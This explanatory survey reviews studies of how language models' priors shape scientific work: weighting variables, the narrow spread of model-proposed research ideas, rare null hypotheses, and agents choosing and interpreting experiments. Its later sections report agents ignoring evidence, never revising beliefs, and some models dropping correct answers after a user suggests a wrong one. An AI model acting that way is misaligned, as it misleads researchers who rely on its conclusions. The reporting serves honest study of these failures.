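Here *L* is the number of versions, *n* is the number of observations, and *C* is a constant that depends on the error measure and how large the predictions can be. Because the possible blends include those made only of versions that ignore the scores, bad scores can make the result worse than the best of those blends by no more than the last term. The guarantee for the retrained versions in step 4 must also allow for the changes that retraining makes.

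That last term can be large. With 20 versions, five folds, 100 observations and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.62, before multiplying by *C*. For comparison, a program that gives both classes a 50% chance has an error of 0.69 on log loss, a common measure of classification error. The guarantee is therefore weak for small datasets, where a language model's knowledge is most useful. With 10,000 observations, the square root falls to about 0.06. The code that Zhang and colleagues tested also departs slightly from the theory by not requiring the shares to add up to 1.

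The experiments provide more evidence about small datasets. On eight datasets, the team compared Statsformer with a version without the scores from OpenAI's o3. The scores reduced errors by 26% on a leukemia dataset with 189 patients and by 0 to 5% on the other seven.

The researchers then reversed the scores, so that the variables o3 had rated least relevant received the highest scores. Statsformer did about as well as the version without scores. This is good evidence that it can detect a thoroughly misleading prior, but such priors are also the easiest to detect.

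### When the model is mostly right

When a variable is surprising, the model's scores are more likely to be right about most variables and wrong about a few. In the earlier example of 15 plausible and 5 implausible variables, high scores for the 15 would improve prediction, so LLM-Lasso would tend to choose a high η. But the same η applies to every variable, so accurate scores for ordinary variables can raise it and make surprising ones harder to select.

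Statsformer has some protection because its blend can include versions that ignore the scores. But it uses those versions only if they improve prediction, and capturing a few weak or rare effects may not improve it enough.

Asking the language model several times is unlikely to expose its mistakes. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to estimate the coefficients themselves, with a margin of uncertainty. The errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, reworded prompts and the two companies' models. Averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one. Skinner and colleagues suggest averaging several sets of scores to make them more stable, but this may do little about errors the sets share.

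Zou and Liu also tested the estimates on 18 outside problems. The estimates improved prediction on six and worsened it on four. A rule that either fully accepted or fully rejected the model's prior accepted a harmful one. Mixing the model's prior with a neutral one, in proportion to the evidence for each, was safer.

### What weights cannot repair

Weights cannot recover a variable that nobody measured or that an earlier step removed. In the Statsformer experiments, before asking o3 for scores, the researchers cut the breast-cancer data from 10,936 gene measurements to the 1,000 genes that varied most between samples, so the method could not find any gene outside that group.

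Data can overrule a prior only if there are enough of them. In the simplest version of the Bayesian model that Zou and Liu used, with uncorrelated variables on a common scale, the final estimate of a coefficient is a weighted average of the language model's guess and the estimate from the data. The guess has this weight:

σ² / (σ² + nτ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the outcome, *n* is the number of observations and τ is the uncertainty of the guess. Suppose the model guesses that a variable has no effect, with τ = 0.1 and σ² = 1. The guess then gets 83% of the weight in the estimate with 20 observations, 50% with 100 and 9% with 1,000. If the true coefficient is 0.5, the estimate with 20 observations will average only about 0.08.

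Using the data to choose τ helps, but a small sample may not contain enough information to choose it well. Yet good scores also help most when the sample is small. When Zhang and colleagues gave Statsformer perfect scores in a simulation, the scores raised ROC-AUC by 0.147 with 100 observations and 1,000 variables, but by only 0.001 with 500 observations and 30 variables.

Finally, all three methods learn how much weight to give the scores from how well the variables predict or fit the outcome, and Statsformer's guarantee covers only prediction error. A method can satisfy that guarantee and still miss every surprising variable if the familiar ones predict the outcome well enough.

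A researcher looking for surprises could run the same analysis with η = 0 and examine the variables selected only in that run. This takes little computing time but can produce many false leads. In Skinner and colleagues' simulation with a score quality of 0.7, about 390 irrelevant variables had the lowest score, compared with one or two relevant ones. From this group, the ordinary Lasso would have picked 20 to 30 irrelevant variables for every relevant one.

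## Which hypotheses models propose

LLM-Lasso, the LLM Sparsity Prior and Statsformer start from a complete list of variables, so strong data can still favor a variable that the language model scored badly. But when a researcher asks a model what might explain a result, the only candidates are the ones the model writes, and no later experiment can favor an explanation that nobody wrote down. Several research teams have studied this step by collecting thousands of proposals from models and comparing them with the work of human scientists.

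### How widely the proposals spread

In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) collected 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer treatment to offshore wind power. Each idea started from the titles and abstracts of five related papers. Four open models with 8 to 35 billion parameters wrote nearly all the ideas, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 accounted for about 1% of the runs.

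The models wrote proposals inside five agent frameworks, programs that organize the work. The simplest prompted the model once for a novel idea. In the other four, the model could also search for more papers. AI Scientist had it revise its idea over several rounds, and ResearchAgent had it choose a problem, then a method, then an experiment. Agent Laboratory simulated a conversation between a postdoc and a doctoral student, and Co-Scientist ran a tournament among hypotheses. The prompts in all five called for originality, and Agent Laboratory's called for an idea "very innovative and unlike anything seen before".

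Tang and Yang compared ideas with papers by reducing each to its research question and method, then turning the result into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The cosine distance between two embeddings is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

| Measure | Definition | Models' ideas | Human papers |
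|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Average distance between two texts in the same research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the start | Distance between a text and the average of the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Coverage of next year's topics | Share of the following year's most common keywords (the top 10% in the field) that appear in the texts | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The human papers in the first row are the starting papers. In the other two rows, they are later papers that cite at least one of the five.

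The models' ideas were about 7.5% less spread out than the human papers. The gap appeared in 11 of the 12 fields. The exception was mathematics, where the models' ideas were slightly more varied, though the difference could be chance. Using several models closed about a third of the gap, since ideas from different models were 0.570 apart on average.

This comparison is between many human authors, each with their own training and data, and only five models. Five scientists who each had to produce thousands of ideas might repeat themselves too. The result is therefore a better guide to what would happen if a whole field took its ideas from the same few models than to whether a model is less imaginative than a person. Some of the crowding may also come from the design, because all 20 combinations of framework and open model worked from the same sets of five papers. Greater breadth is not always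 better either, because embeddings do not distinguish bold ideas from irrelevant ones.

The gap in distance partly reflects the prompts' instructions. A human paper could qualify by citing one of the five starting papers, perhaps in passing, while the simplest prompt required the model to ground its idea in all five. Ideas from that prompt stayed closest to the starting papers, at a distance of 0.265. Agent Laboratory's ideas reached 0.382, not far short of the human papers, but had the lowest breadth of any framework, at 0.541, so they moved away from the starting papers without spreading out.

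Coverage of next year's topics is weak evidence about conventional wisdom, because it gives credit for ideas on subjects that become popular and none for ideas on subjects that nobody else noticed. The models' lower coverage means that they anticipated less of what their fields went on to study, not that they favored established views. Tang and Yang also found that the models' ideas resembled papers with fewer citations, but among human papers such resemblance only weakly predicts a paper's own citations (correlation 0.155).

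Results from small open models may be weak evidence about today's best systems. GPT-5.4's hypotheses were no broader than those of the other models, scoring 0.518 against 0.585 for the matching human papers, but it worked only from papers published in 2022.

### Assigning topics

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) used more recent models and gave them more to read. Their agents could search between 30,000 and 95,000 papers in each of four areas of AI research, covering the literature up to the end of 2025. The agents wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with papers published in 2026.

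A language model summarized each proposal and each paper under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model then judged whether similar documents agreed under each heading. The diversity score is the share of a proposal's content that no similar proposal repeats, with more weight on headings where human papers rarely agree. These are the scores for two of the six models in machine learning systems, where the human papers scored 85.0%:

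| Model | Agents chose their own topics | Researchers assigned topics | Assigned topics, and later agents could read earlier proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31.9% | 74.3% | 78.0% |
| K2 Horizon | 48.6% | 82.8% | 84.6% |

Much of the repetition evidently came from agents choosing the same few topics, since assigning them topics removed most of it. Still, no group of proposals reached the human level, and the gap was wider in some areas. In code generation, K2 Horizon was at about 77%, compared with 87% for the human papers.

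More variety did not bring the proposals much closer to what human researchers went on to do. The 2026 papers shared 11 to 14% of their weighted content with other 2026 papers, and the proposals covered only 18% as much of the papers' content on average. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals raised that 18% only slightly.

A proposal that matches no human paper could be a poor idea or a good one that people had overlooked. To find out which was more common, Zhong and colleagues asked eleven reviewers to rate proposals and human papers without knowing which was which. On a 100-point scale of expected success, proposals with a human counterpart scored 15 points below the papers they matched, while proposals without one scored 26 points below the unmatched human papers. The unusual proposals looked weaker, but nobody carried them out, and reviewers may mark an idea down because it is unfamiliar.

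### Old questions and a short list of methods

Of the models' ideas that Tang and Yang collected, 10.5% had a research question that was missing from the five starting papers, while 90.4% used a method that was missing from them. New questions were more common in sociology and business than in the natural sciences. It is hard to say whether 10.5% is low without the same count for human papers, since most human research also works on existing questions.

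In *Thinking Like a Scientist?*, Carlon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 how to investigate the research questions of 1,000 recent computer-science papers. They compared the suggestions with the papers' own methods, including which AI models each study had used. The language models' suggestions were much less varied. The effective number, which is how many equally common choices would produce the same variety, was 1,232 for the papers and between 59 and 96 for the language models.

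The language models' rankings of the options also tended to correlate more strongly with one another (0.55 to 0.68) than with the papers (0.33 to 0.56). The language models most often left out models from universities and small groups that appeared only once in the data. Some of these omissions may be unavoidable, since a language model cannot name a system that came out after its training or that researchers built for their own study. Carlon and colleagues measured only first suggestions and did not test whether the papers' choices were better.

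### Combining what is already there

Given five papers on learning from networks of linked data, one agent in Tang and Yang's study proposed a system that combined techniques from four of them. The same pattern appears in much of this work.

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, measured how common such combinations are. For each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, a language model extracted the main idea and identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it. Nine other model settings then each proposed an idea based on the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers. Finally, GPT-5.4-mini sorted the human and machine ideas into seven kinds of motivation and seven kinds of method.

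To measure how evenly the ideas were spread over the seven kinds, Chen and colleagues used normalized entropy:

spread = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + p₇ log₂ p₇) / log₂ 7

Here p₁ to p₇ are the shares of ideas in each category. The result is 1 if every category has the same share and 0 if one category has all the ideas. If two categories each have half, it is 0.36.

| | Human papers | Nine model settings |
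|---|---|---|
| Motivation is to connect separate lines of work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Method is to combine or unify existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Spread over seven motivations | 0.926 | 0.550–0.758 |
| Spread over seven methods | 0.920 | 0.723–0.879 |

Chen and colleagues also reduced each idea to a single sentence and looked at its main verb. For two of the models, the verb was "integrate" in 34% of cases, compared with 2% for human papers. The verb was "replace" for 9% of human papers and less than 1% of the models' ideas. People more often took an existing method and changed one part of it.

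A model can write good individual ideas and still repeat the same kind of idea. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly better than the human papers on how precisely it identified the obstacle to overcome, but the motivations it gave for its ideas were much more concentrated than those in the papers.

The task itself encouraged combination, because the models received a small bundle of papers and had to find gaps across them. The human authors never worked from such a bundle, which a language model had reconstructed from their finished paper. The prompt for extracting the human ideas also asked how each paper departed from earlier work, which may have made some human combinations look like something else. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when they reworded the request to the models, but the models still received the bundle. When they gave two models summaries of the full papers instead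 of abstracts, the models did not become any more like the human authors.

### Bets that an effect is absent

Here, a null hypothesis means a researcher's bet that an expected effect or relationship is absent. It differs from the formal statement of "no difference" in most statistical tests, which the researcher usually hopes to reject. The bet contradicts what people in the field expect, so it is a good test of whether a model will propose something that looks unlikely.

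Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, counted these bets as part of a large survey. They used 121,640 preprints, most of them in biology and medicine, and proceeded as follows:

1. OpenAI's o3-mini extracted from each preprint the authors' hypotheses, the puzzle they were trying to solve and the background facts.
2. A filter discarded any puzzle or background that came too close to the authors' hypotheses.
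3. Twenty-six models received the puzzle and background and proposed as many hypotheses as the authors had stated.
4. The authors received five of the models' hypotheses about their own paper and rated them for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue them.

The 25,139 usable sets of ratings came from 5,259 scientists, who tended to favor probable, familiar hypotheses, but their ratings do not affect the count of null hypotheses. Nearly all the authors confirmed that the extracted puzzle and hypotheses were accurate.

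The papers' authors predicted a null result in 0.8% of cases, and every model predicted one much less often. In one sample of 10,000 papers, the authors predicted a null result in 103. Llama 3.1 8B predicted one in 33, the most of any of the 18 models, while OpenAI's o1 and a research agent that could search the web each predicted one in a single paper. In 90.6% of the papers where the authors predicted a null result, none of the models did.

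In one example, the authors predicted that changing the political mix of people's social media feeds for six months would not alter their feelings about the opposing party, because those feelings rest on stable identities. GPT-4o proposed that more content from the other side would reduce hostility, and OpenAI's o3 proposed that it would reduce hostility among weak partisans but increase it among strong ones. Both models' hypotheses assumed that changing the feeds would have some effect.

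The authors had an advantage, since many had seen preliminary results, and some may have written their hypotheses after finding no effect. The models also had little room for unusual suggestions. If a paper had two hypotheses, each model could offer only two, and a prediction of no effect might have been its fifth choice. Bao and colleagues also did not check which of the authors' predictions proved correct, so the 90.6% does not measure missed discoveries.

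### Why models propose so few nulls

One possible reason is that a short summary of the puzzle leaves out what would make a null hypothesis interesting. To test this, Bao and colleagues gave the models each paper's introduction, with and without its review of related work, after removing sentences close to the paper's own hypotheses. The models proposed null hypotheses at almost the same rate as before.

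They also repeated the test on journal articles from 2026 that had no preprint version, which the models were very unlikely to have seen in training. People predicted a null result in about 1% of these articles, and no model did so in more than 0.35%.

Publication bias is another possible explanation, because models learn from a record that favors positive results. Bao and colleagues consider this plausible but did not test it directly. It is probably not the whole explanation, because about a quarter of the abstracts they examined in medicine and the social sciences state somewhere that an effect or difference was absent. The models also proposed nulls less often than the papers' authors did. Bao and colleagues suggest that training may make rare forms of reasoning even rarer, because a model compresses the text it learns from.

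Post-training could also be the cause. In this stage, developers teach a raw language model to follow instructions and give answers that people like, which might discourage it from disputing the premise of a question. Bao and colleagues compared three raw models with their post-trained versions. Post-training was associated with 71% fewer null hypotheses in Qwen3-4B and 91% fewer in Ministral-3B, but with 3% more in OLMo-3-7B.

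They conclude that there is no consistent pattern. But two large falls and one very small rise suggest that post-training matters for some models. If nulls were as rare in OLMo's answers as in the other models', a 3% difference would be about one hypothesis.

### Whether reasoning widens the range

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. Bao and colleagues found that models without this step gave similar hypotheses for the same paper, even when the models came from different companies. Reasoning models gave more varied hypotheses, and the diversity of these hypotheses did not differ significantly from that of the human authors' hypotheses.

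Chen and colleagues found the opposite when they turned on reasoning in two models. The share of ideas that set out to connect separate lines of work rose from 49.7% to 71.1% in Qwen3-8B, and from 52.2% to 59.1% in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The mix of motivations and methods in both models' ideas also moved further from the human mix.

Bao and colleagues treated each hypothesis as a step away from its puzzle and used embeddings to measure how widely the steps spread, while Chen and colleagues counted kinds of idea. A model that proposed uniting two theories in every field of science could score well on the first measure and badly on the second.

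Bao and colleagues compared seven reasoning models with nineteen others that differed from them in many ways besides reasoning. Chen and colleagues compared each model with itself, which isolates the effect of reasoning better, but they tested only two models, one of them small.

Null hypotheses are another reason to be cautious about the first measure. OpenAI's reasoning models o1, o3, o3-mini and o4-mini were among the least likely to propose a null, with one or two cases each in the sample of 10,000 papers. Their hypotheses could be as diverse as human ones and still almost never include one that predicts no effect. Embeddings may miss this, because "the drug improves sleep" and "the drug does not improve sleep" are about the same subject and use nearly the same words.

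### Whether the prior is the cause

The comparisons by Tang and Yang, Carlon and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues show that models concentrate their proposals, but not that the models' priors are responsible. Proposals could also cluster because the models received the same few papers or the same instructions, or because each agent worked without knowing what the others had proposed. Human researchers usually know something about their rivals' work and have a reason to do something different.

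Zhong and colleagues separated some of these causes by keeping the model the same and changing only what it knew about its task. Assigning topics raised K2 Horizon's diversity from 49% to 83%, so the model could write about many topics it had seldom chosen itself. In this case, its default choices reflected a tendency that a simple instruction could overcome. Access to other agents' proposals increased diversity only a little more.

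The low rate of null hypotheses, however, persisted when Bao and colleagues supplied more background, which suggests that the cause is something the models learned in training rather than a lack of information. Comparing raw and post-trained models tests this more directly, because the training itself differs, but the results were mixed.

The clearest evidence that a prior shapes what a model proposes still comes from the experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which reversing the labels on the examples made little difference to the accuracy of the models' rules. That experiment put the prior in conflict with the data, which none of the studies of research ideas did. But a rule for spotting fake hotel reviews, like those the models proposed in the experiment, is much simpler than a research hypothesis.

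Trends in published research are less direct evidence of what models propose. Bao and colleagues examined 39 million papers in medicine and the social sciences. The share of abstracts with at least one null statement had been rising, but it fell after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. AI editing alone does not seem to explain the fall, because the rate of null statements stayed the same when the team had a model polish 100,000 abstracts from 2019. Researchers may be taking more hypotheses from models, or they may be using larger datasets, in which even small effects are statistically significant.

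Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 41 million papers and reported in *Nature* that AI tools increase the impact of individual scientists but narrow the focus of science as a whole. Most of the tools were not language models. They included earlier kinds of machine learning, which need large datasets and so draw researchers toward subjects with plenty of data. This can narrow research even if the tools propose no hypotheses.

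## Choosing experiments and learning from the results

After proposing a hypothesis, a model may also choose the experiment and interpret the result. Evidence can overcome the model's initial doubts about a hypothesis only if the experiment could produce a result that favors it over its rivals and the model takes that result into account.

### Tests that could prove a guess wrong

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason showed 29 people the numbers 2-4-6 and told them the numbers followed a hidden rule. To find the rule, they proposed other sets of three numbers and learned whether each one followed it.

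Suppose a player guesses that the rule is "even numbers that go up by two" and tries 8-10-12, then 20-22-24. The answer is yes both times. But Wason's rule was "any three numbers in increasing order", which also predicts a yes for both tests, so each answer has a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two rules. If the player began by thinking the wrong rule nine times as likely as the right one, it will still seem nine times as likely after a hundred such tests. Trying 1-2-3 would distinguish the two rules, because only the right one predicts a yes.

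A test is compatible if the numbers fit the player's current guess, and incompatible otherwise. The six people whose first answer was right had tried 1.79 incompatible tests for every compatible one, compared with 0.24 for people whose first answer was wrong. Confirmation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's own belief.

A compatible test can still prove a guess wrong, as the psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987. If a player guesses "increasing numbers" and the rule is "increasing even numbers", then 1-2-3 fits the guess but gets a no. An incompatible test such as 3-2-1 would get a no under either rule, so the player would learn nothing. Compatible tests are useful when a guess is too broad, as in this example, and incompatible tests are useful when it is too narrow.

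Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, tested language models on a version of this game in which most of the hidden rules were broad. Each game began with three numbers that fitted four rules. For example, −9, 55, −71 are all odd, have the largest number in the middle, include both positive and negative numbers, and contain a multiple of three. The model then guessed the rule and tested a new set of numbers, up to 45 times. Eight models played, three of them both with and without written reasoning before each answer, which made eleven setups.

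All eleven setups ran more compatible tests than incompatible ones, with 0.14 to 0.72 incompatible tests for each compatible one. They found the rule in 6% to 73% of the 80 games.

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. One told the model to pick a property of its last test and try numbers that were opposite in that respect. The other asked for two rules, one for the numbers that fitted and one for those that did not. In the six setups with reasoning, these prompts raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. In the five without it, the opposites prompt raised the rate from 19% to 25%, but the two-rule prompt lowered it to 13%. The table shows the effect of the opposites prompt on some of the models:

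| Model | Games won | Incompatible tests per compatible test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 33% → 36% | 0.50 → 0.63 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 41% → 61% | 0.14 → 0.54 |
| QwQ-32B | 50% → 59% | 0.36 → 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 11% → 16% | 0.25 → 0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% → 78% | 0.66 → 0.75 |

Setups that ran more incompatible tests generally won more games, but confirmation bias cannot be the whole explanation. QwQ-32B won more games with the prompt although its mix of tests hardly changed. Qwen3-32B won more games with reasoning even though it ran a smaller share of incompatible tests. The prompt led Qwen3-32B to write about 40% more text per turn when reasoning, which may account for some of the gain.

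Training can change how a model chooses tests. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to imitate the tests it had chosen under the opposites prompt. The trained model won more games than before, even without the prompt, and also got better at correcting its own mistakes in mathematics. Given up to five further attempts at each problem, it solved 60% of a set of competition problems, up from 33% before training.

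### Whether results change what a model tries next

An agent can seem to learn from experiments even if it would have made the same choices without seeing the results. *BioDiscoveryAgent* (Roohani, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that chooses genes to alter, sees which ones have the desired effect on cells, and then chooses the next batch. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent was on average 21% better at finding relevant genes than Bayesian optimization, a family of statistical methods that use past results to choose the next experiment.

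Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested whether the results contributed to this success. They ran a version of the agent without its extra tools and scrambled the feedback, so that it saw each gene paired with another gene's result. The agent chose 128 genes in each of five rounds, from more than 18,000. The table adds up the hits, meaning genes with a strong enough effect, over five datasets:

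| Model | Hits with true results | Hits with scrambled results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 265 | 270 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 183 | 195 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 139 | 150 |

False feedback did not hurt the models' performance, so their choices must have come almost entirely from what they already knew about the genes. Gupta and colleagues drew the same conclusion about agents that search for molecules with a desired property.

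They also argue that statistical methods consistently beat the agents, which was mostly true for the two small models. But on three of the five datasets, Claude found more hits when given scrambled results than either of two statistical methods found with true ones. The comparison was uneven because the statistical methods had to rely on gene descriptions taken from the small models. On a fourth dataset, one of the statistical methods found 148 hits and Claude found fewer than 60. Depending on the problem, a good prior can help more than five rounds of learning, or much less.

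Newer models do use experimental results. In *Biology-in-the-loop*, Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026) compiled AssayBench-Loop, a collection of 1,389 past CRISPR screens. These experiments alter thousands of genes to see which ones affect a cell. They replayed 20 of the screens with language models, which chose 100 genes in each of ten rounds. In one version the models saw which of their earlier choices had been hits, while in the other they saw only which genes they had already tried.

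| Model | Share of all hits found, with results | Without results |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.6% | 22.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.0% | 19.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.2% | 18.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15.7% | 14.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 13.9% | 12.1% |

Every model found fewer hits when it could not see the results of its experiments, but each kept 80 to 91% of its advantage over random choice, which found 4.9% of the hits. Kimi and Claude often listed fewer than 100 genes, which lowered their totals.

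Gupta and colleagues scrambled the experimental results, while Edwards and colleagues withheld them. Scrambled results should do more damage than missing ones to a model that uses them, because they point it toward the wrong genes. Gupta and colleagues found no damage, which is stronger evidence that their models ignored feedback than the same finding with withheld results would be. Edwards and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by Wainrib and colleagues, which also scrambled the results and found that sufficiently capable models benefit from true ones. The change since 2025 is therefore probably due more to better models than to the difference in controls. It is no longer true that language models in general ignore experimental results, though their priors still account for most of their success.

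The test itself may partly explain this. The 20 screens date from after 2021, so the models' training data may have covered some of the findings. That would make feedback seem less necessary than it would be in a new experiment.

A program designed to learn from feedback benefited more from it than the language models did. Edwards and colleagues trained AssayFormer, which has only about 4 million parameters, on 1,349 earlier screens. It started behind the language models but kept improving as results came in, while Gemini's progress slowed. By the end, AssayFormer had found 23.2% of the hits. The best combination, which used a language model for the first three rounds and AssayFormer for the other seven, found 27.7%.

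The language models also searched a narrower range of biology. Edwards and colleagues grouped genes by biological process and measured the variety of the choices in each screen as an effective number of processes. Gemini's choices covered 35, AssayFormer's 47 and random choices 57. AssayFormer found almost as many hits as Gemini, so finding that many did not require such a narrow search, although a narrow search can be sensible because hits often occur in related genes. Edwards and colleagues did not report how many of the hits were in little-studied genes, which would show more directly what the language models missed.

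Another of their experiments suggests that textbook knowledge can be a poor guide to new results. AssayFormer starts with a numerical description of each gene. Descriptions based on text about genes matched known biological relationships well but gave no better results than random numbers. The most successful descriptions matched those relationships less well. They were based on the pattern of hits in past screens, which gave them an advantage because AssayFormer had to predict the same kind of experiment.

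Language models can make some use of feedback even when a problem has no familiar subject matter. In *Do Language Models Provide Useful Priors for Autonomous Scientific Search?*, a model searched for the lowest point of a mathematical function and received only a score for each attempt. It did better than random search but much worse than a standard optimization program. Combining the model with the program gave the best average result, though results varied widely between runs.

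### Keeping a hypothesis despite the evidence

The gene experiments measured whether results changed the next choice. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) instead studied how agents reasoned about their results. They gave agents tasks in eight areas, such as running molecular simulations, working out how a hidden electrical circuit was wired, and adding chemicals to a solution to identify what was dissolved in it. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or the open model GPT-OSS-120B.

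The team labelled each step in a sample of the agents' written records as, for example, a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence or a change of belief. They then looked for patterns in how the steps were connected:

- In 68% of the records, the agent obtained evidence and went on without using it.
- In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it did not test.
- In 71%, it never revised a belief.
- In 26%, it revised a belief because evidence had contradicted it.

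According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, the 68% counts any of the 619 runs in which the agent ignored evidence at least once. A long run with one lapse therefore counts the same as one with many. The 26% is a share of all runs, including any in which the evidence never contradicted the agent's belief, so it does not mean that agents kept refuted beliefs 74% of the time.

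Agents also ignored evidence more often in routine procedures (82%) than in tasks that required them to work out something hidden (60%). Some of the unused results in routine work may not have mattered.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test, did the labelling. Human experts agreed with its labels about 96% of the time in a check of 25 records. However, evidence that a written record doesn't mention may still have influenced the agent.

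Better instructions and tools may not solve the problem. Of the differences in success that the team's statistical model could explain, the language models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% and the software around them for only 1.5%. In the harder tasks, giving an agent the first steps of a successful run helped only when those steps included almost the whole solution.

Later models differ widely in how they handle a mistaken starting belief. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, had agents answer questions about fictional people and events by searching a small set of documents. In one version, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. The table shows the resulting drop, in percentage points, in three rates: correct answers, searches that found evidence against the suggestion, and runs in which the agent opened such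 evidence.

| Model | Correct answers | Found contrary evidence | Opened contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss. The two GPT models mostly failed to find the contrary evidence. Qwen3-Next usually found it but opened it less often. GLM-5 and Haiku opened it about as often as before but still gave more wrong answers.

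The GPT models' losses may be partly due to the search tool, which matched keywords. An agent that searched for the suggested name would mainly get documents containing it. The suggestion also came from a user, so some models may have been following the user's suggestion rather than their own priors.

Telling an agent to look for evidence against its leading hypothesis had mixed effects. GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30 percentage points, even though it opened contrary evidence about as often as before. MiniMax opened contrary evidence 7 percentage points more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

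Xiao and Yu found that past work can also keep an agent on an unproductive line of search. They began some sessions with a record of ten unsuccessful searches. Qwen3-Next then switched to a more productive line of search in 23.5% of cases, compared with 87% after an equally long record of unrelated searches. Seven other models were also less likely to switch after the unsuccessful searches, but by only 4 to 17 percentage points.

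Models sometimes keep a conclusion even after they correctly identify evidence against it. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) gave nine models general rules about things with made-up names, then revealed new facts one at a time, including exceptions to the rules. In one set of puzzles, they asked after each fact whether a conclusion still held and whether the fact had strengthened or weakened it. Nearly all the models were more accurate when a fact supported their current answer than when it contradicted it. Several correctly said that a fact weakened the conclusion but kept their answer about whether the conclusion held.

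Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but repetition could produce the same pattern. A model can be right by repeating its current answer when a fact supports that answer, but it has to change its answer to be right when a fact contradicts it.

One possible remedy is to make an agent record how likely it thinks each hypothesis is and revise that estimate after each result. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists (2026)* describes one such procedure, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. Without the protocol, the agent went straight from evidence to new hypotheses and tests and never recorded a change of belief. When it used the protocol, it also revised its recorded beliefs, and evidence overturned some of its initial judgments. However, hypotheses it had rated as likely tended to survive. They may have deserved their high ratings, or the agent may not have tested them severely enough.

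### Repairing a system without finding the fault

An agent may also run a revealing experiment, remember the result and still reach the wrong conclusion. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, using simulated organisms. Each had 20 genes that influenced one another, three external signals and three measurable traits. The organism was ill because of a hidden fault, either a gene stuck at high or low activity or a signal stuck on. An agent could run up to 31 experiments, such as blocking a gene or increasing its activity. It then had to name the fault before trying a repair.

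All seven models were better at repair than at diagnosis. In a set of 20 organisms, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both repaired all 20, but Opus scored 55% on diagnosis and Sonnet scored 35%. GPT-5.1 repaired 40% and scored 15% on diagnosis.

Repair can succeed without a correct diagnosis because one gene can compensate for another. If a faulty gene makes a second gene overactive, blocking the second may restore the organism to health without fixing the first. A simple program that blocked each gene once and added up the effects repaired 70% of the organisms but scored only 10% on diagnosis. *CausalGame (2026)* reports a similar gap for 30 models that had to survive in simulated games. Even successful agents struggled to identify the hidden mechanism, and more computation for reasoning did not consistently help.

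Gogleva and colleagues looked for the point where diagnosis failed. Because they had built the organisms, they could calculate the effect of every possible fault in every possible experiment. The available experiments were enough to identify the fault in 53 of the 60 organisms they used.

The agents were not good at choosing informative experiments. In 43 organisms, at least one fault other than the true one would have produced the same initial symptoms but a different result in some experiment. Of the experiments the agents chose for these organisms, 24.1% could distinguish the true fault from such an alternative, compared with 19.2% of randomly chosen experiments.

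Even so, they ran so many experiments that 91% of sessions included at least one that could do this. The diagnosis was correct in only 30% of those sessions. In one case, an agent suspected the wrong gene and ran three experiments on it. All three results favored the true fault, but after 14 more experiments the agent still named the wrong gene.

To find out why, the team gave all seven models the same records of experiments, nearly all from Opus 4.6, with different amounts of help:

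| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One result, two possible faults and what each predicted | 97–100% |
| The full record, two possible faults and what each predicted | 88–100% |
| The full record and two possible faults | 51–74% |
| The full record only | 37–77% |

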